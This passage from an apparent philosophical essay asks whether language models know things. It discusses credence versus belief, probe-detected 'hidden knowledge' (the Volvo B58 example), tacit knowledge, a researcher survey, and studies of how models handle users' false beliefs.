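The accounts disagree most about the 60% case. Suppose the model names Fincher in every sample but gives its confidence as 60%. If it is calibrated, only 60% of its answers at that level are right, and a reliabilist who groups answers by confidence will say that it doesn't know. But 60% is the accuracy of the whole group, and this answer may be one that the model would never get wrong, which would make it safe. If the model is instead underconfident, and nearly all its 60% answers are right, the reliabilist has no objection on this grouping either, and the model is in Jean's position.

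On Williamson's account, to tell whether the model believes its answer, we would have to see what it does next. If it goes on to write "so it came out before Fincher's *Panic Room*", it is using the answer as a premise. If it writes that there is a 60% chance Fincher directed the film and suggests checking, it is using the probability as its premise. A single use isn't enough to show belief, though, because Williamson points out that people may rely on a proposition they don't believe when little is at stake. A model that has to choose an option on a multiple-choice test is in a similar situation.

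If a model gives the right answer only once in ten samples, that answer is normally lucky, because the model could easily have given the wrong answer, "Tarantino", as it usually does. The answer isn't lucky if the network strongly favours it and it is rare only because the sampling temperature is very high.

A confident error is not knowledge under any theory of knowledge, since what one knows has to be true. But the model may still have been justified in its confidence. If every respectable source in its training text repeated the same myth, high confidence was a reasonable response to the evidence.

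### High confidence that falls short of knowledge

Even very high confidence may not amount to outright belief. Williamson's example is Lottie, who knows that her ticket is one of 10,000 in a fair lottery with one winner. She cautiously forms no belief about whether it will lose, but she bets as someone should if they think its chance of losing is 0.9999, so her credence is 0.9999. Her ticket then wins. Williamson argues that Lottie was not mistaken about anything, so her credence did not amount to an outright belief that the ticket would lose, because that belief would have been false.

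Raising the credence to 1 makes no difference. In a second example, Indira considers an infinite series of tosses of a fair coin. The probability of at least one tail is 1, but getting only heads is still possible, and she declines to believe that a tail will come up. Philosophers who identify belief with a high enough credence would reply that Lottie reasonably but wrongly believed her ticket would lose. But they would still have to explain why it seems that she didn't know it would lose, even in a version of the story where it does.

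When a model learns from its own record how confident to be, its confidence is similar to Lottie's. Suppose it writes 99% after "David Fincher" only because it gets 99% of questions about famous films right. That figure supports thinking the answer is probably right, as the number of tickets supports thinking Lottie's will probably lose, but the figure isn't based on anything about Fincher in particular. The model may still know who directed the film, if it has stored the fact and retrieved it, but its confidence, however accurate, would not be what makes this knowledge.

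Williamson also distinguishes the strength of a belief from credence. Someone's willingness to rely on a proposition can depend on the stakes, and a strong belief is one they keep relying on as the stakes rise. An AI agent might use "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" in a draft email but look it up before ordering 5,000 posters, even if its credence is 95% both times. Researchers could measure strength of belief by keeping the question fixed and raising the stakes. This measure would differ from calibration and AUROC, and on a knowledge-first view it would be closer to what matters.

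### Right answers that a model never gives

The last row of the table describes something that researchers have observed. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of an answer by how well it ranks the candidates. A researcher chooses a way of scoring answers, takes every pair of a right answer and a plausible wrong one, and computes

$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

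Different wordings of the right answer count separately. The full definition also averages over wordings of the question, though the experiment used only one wording. By this definition, a model has perfect knowledge of a fact if $K = 1$. It has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal activations gives a higher average $K$ over many facts than any score based on its output probabilities.

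They tested three post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from Meta, Mistral and Google, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers at a temperature of 1 and added the right answer if it had not come up. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on other questions. The table shows the scores that Google's Gemma 2 9B gave when asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

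| Answer | Output probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model would usually answer "BMW", but the probe ranks both correct answers highest. In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe ranked answers better than output probability, length-adjusted output probability or P(True) did. Its average relative advantage over the best of these three measures was 40%, ranging from 14% for the Llama model to 57% for Gemma.

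For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the model never produced the right answer in its samples, but the probe still ranked it above every wrong one. The figure fell to 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required the right answer to have an output probability below 0.01.

The 9% is more impressive if each question had many different wrong answers. With ten per question, ranking the answers at random would give a figure of about 5% of all questions, but with a hundred, only about 0.6%. The probe may also have learned which record labels or manufacturers are often the right answer. Gekhman and colleagues limited this risk by choosing types of question whose answers are hard to guess.

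Perfect knowledge in this sense doesn't require confidence. In the Volvo example, the probe gives "Volvo Buses" a probability of 0.465 and "Volvo" only 0.080, so it rates both right answers as more likely wrong than right. They rank first only because it rates the wrong answers even lower. The definition requires the probe to rank right answers above wrong ones for the same question, but doesn't require its probabilities to be calibrated. Gekhman and colleagues prefer comparing answers to judging them one at a time, because a system can detect that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

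Most philosophical accounts require more than a good ranking. The model is disposed to answer "BMW", so a dispositionalist would have little reason to say that it believes the right answer. A representationalist could say it does if the network used the information that the probe detects, but the probe shows only that the network contains that information. Reliability and safety are conditions on beliefs, so they don't apply until we have identified a belief.

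Gekhman and colleagues compare these cases to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. Someone in that state can't produce the word but recognises it on hearing it. P(True) comes closest to testing recognition, and it ranked answers better than output probability did. But it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, so in this example the model did not fully recognise the right answer either. Jean, by comparison, produces his date as soon as someone presses him for a guess.

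A weaker notion of knowledge might fit better. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, a concept she takes from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system with explicit knowledge looks up a stored statement, such as "Paris is the capital of France". A system merely conforms to a rule if its outputs match the rule, however it produces them. Tacit knowledge is between the two. An internal structure corresponding to the rule causes the outputs, but the system contains no statement of the rule.

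Budding's evidence includes an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited a model's internal representation so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model's output then also mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower, which would not happen if the edit had changed only one memorised sentence. Nobody has shown that the facts Gekhman and colleagues found affect a model's other outputs in this way. To count as tacit knowledge, the information about Volvo Buses would have to affect the model's behaviour, for instance its answers about the company's other products.

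### How researchers use the word

Fierro and colleagues turned five definitions of knowledge into tests for language models and asked 105 people what they thought of each. About half the respondents were philosophers and just over a third were computer scientists.

| Knowledge is | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief that fits with one's other beliefs | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
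| Justified true belief | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| A basic state that we can't define in other terms | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Belief that results from intellectual virtue, such as aiming at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that leads to correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

In a small survey from 2024, 54% of philosophers said that language models do not know things now, and 11% said that they do. Among computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. More respondents thought that models could know things in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists), and few ruled out knowledge in non-humans generally. Given its size and age, the survey is better evidence of how far the two professions differed than of what either thinks today.

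The third row is not good evidence against Williamson. Fierro and colleagues attribute the definition to him, but in their version for language models, a model knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank", and his view of knowledge doesn't involve such a store.

Their tests also treat confidence as part of knowledge. They define a model's belief as a claim it holds with high confidence compared with the alternatives, and every definition of knowledge but the third requires belief. By the definitions that require belief, a model in Jean's position would know nothing about Elizabeth's death. But the confidence only has to be high, not well placed, so a model equally sure of everything could still pass on the facts it got right.

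In their example, Meta's Llama-3-8B answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so Fierro and colleagues conclude that, by the first definition, the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals, though it does by the second and fifth. The first definition seems too strict. Many people would give the same three answers, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is a generalisation that allows for exceptions, and we would still say that they know what a platypus is.

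Perhaps "know" needs a separate sense for language models. In *What Does a Large Language Model Know?*, a lecture to neuroscientists, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2024) suggests that a language model realises a certain type of mind and, with it, a certain type of knowledge. She then asks how people can infer that a model has such knowledge and how it relates to human knowledge. A separate concept would avoid forcing cases like the hidden facts and the platypuses into definitions made for people. "The model knows" would then be a weaker claim than most readers take it to be, unless the speaker explained which kind of knowledge they meant.

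### Whether models can handle "know" and "believe"

We can take a model's "I know" at face value only if the model uses the word "know" as we do. One basic rule of that use is that people can believe false things but can't know them. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on this and related distinctions, using a set of 13,000 questions called KaBLE, and found that the models had a weak grasp of the rule that knowledge requires truth.

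The models also had trouble with questions about belief. A typical question has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where X may be false. The answer is yes either way, because the question is about what the speaker believes. When the belief was false, the models got only 54.4% of such questions right, compared with 80.7% when the believer was a third person, such as Mary.

The problem is much smaller in newer models for third-person beliefs, but only slightly smaller for first-person ones. The journal version of the study covered 24 models. According to Nature Asia's press release on it, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. For third-person beliefs, the loss of accuracy fell from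 15.5% in older models to 1.6% in newer ones.

That difference suggests that the newer models have the concept of a false belief, and that something else goes wrong when the user is the believer. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, attribute the errors to confusion about the task, with the model checking whether X is true instead of whether the user believes it. They gave ten open models the same first-person questions with 18 different expressions in place of "believe". In a sample of the models' written reasoning, answers about false claims were right 25.1% of the time when the reasoning consisted mainly of fact-checking and 75.8% when it did not.

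Adding an instruction to the prompt tested whether fact-checking caused the errors. With "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", average accuracy on false claims was 48.3% without the instruction, 80.7% when it forbade fact-checking and 37.2% when it required fact-checking. The models could therefore mostly do the task, but by default they were checking facts instead. About a fifth of the answers were still wrong when fact-checking was forbidden, so confusion about the task may not explain all the errors.

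The size of the error depended on the expression. Accuracy was lower on false claims than on true ones by 28 percentage points with "believe", 49 with "am certain" and 50 with "vaguely remember". With "seriously doubt", it was 14 points higher on false claims. This fits the explanation, since a model that checks facts will agree that the user doubts a false claim but be less likely to agree that they doubt a true one.

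"Vaguely remember" may be a special case. In ordinary English, people can't remember something that never happened, however vividly they seem to. If a user claims to remember that X and X is false, "no" is arguably the right answer to "Do I vaguely remember that X?", but Nguyen and Salim count it as an error. Part of the largest gap may therefore come from models using "remember" correctly.

The results for "certain" are more relevant to reports of confidence. When the user claimed to be 80% confident or less, the five largest models acknowledged this at least 73% of the time, whether or not the claim was true. When the user claimed to be 100% confident, their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points on false claims but hardly changed on true ones. The models seem to have treated complete confidence as requiring truth, as knowledge does. But people can be completely sure of something false. A model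 that confuses being sure with being right could write "100%" to mean that an answer is true, rather than to report how sure it is.

All these questions concern the user's beliefs, and a model might handle its own differently. Nguyen and Salim also did not test "know". A direct test would show a model that an answer it had given confidently was wrong. Someone who discovers that Fincher didn't direct a film can still say "I believed he did" but has to take back "I knew he did". A model that uses the two words properly should likewise take back only "I knew".
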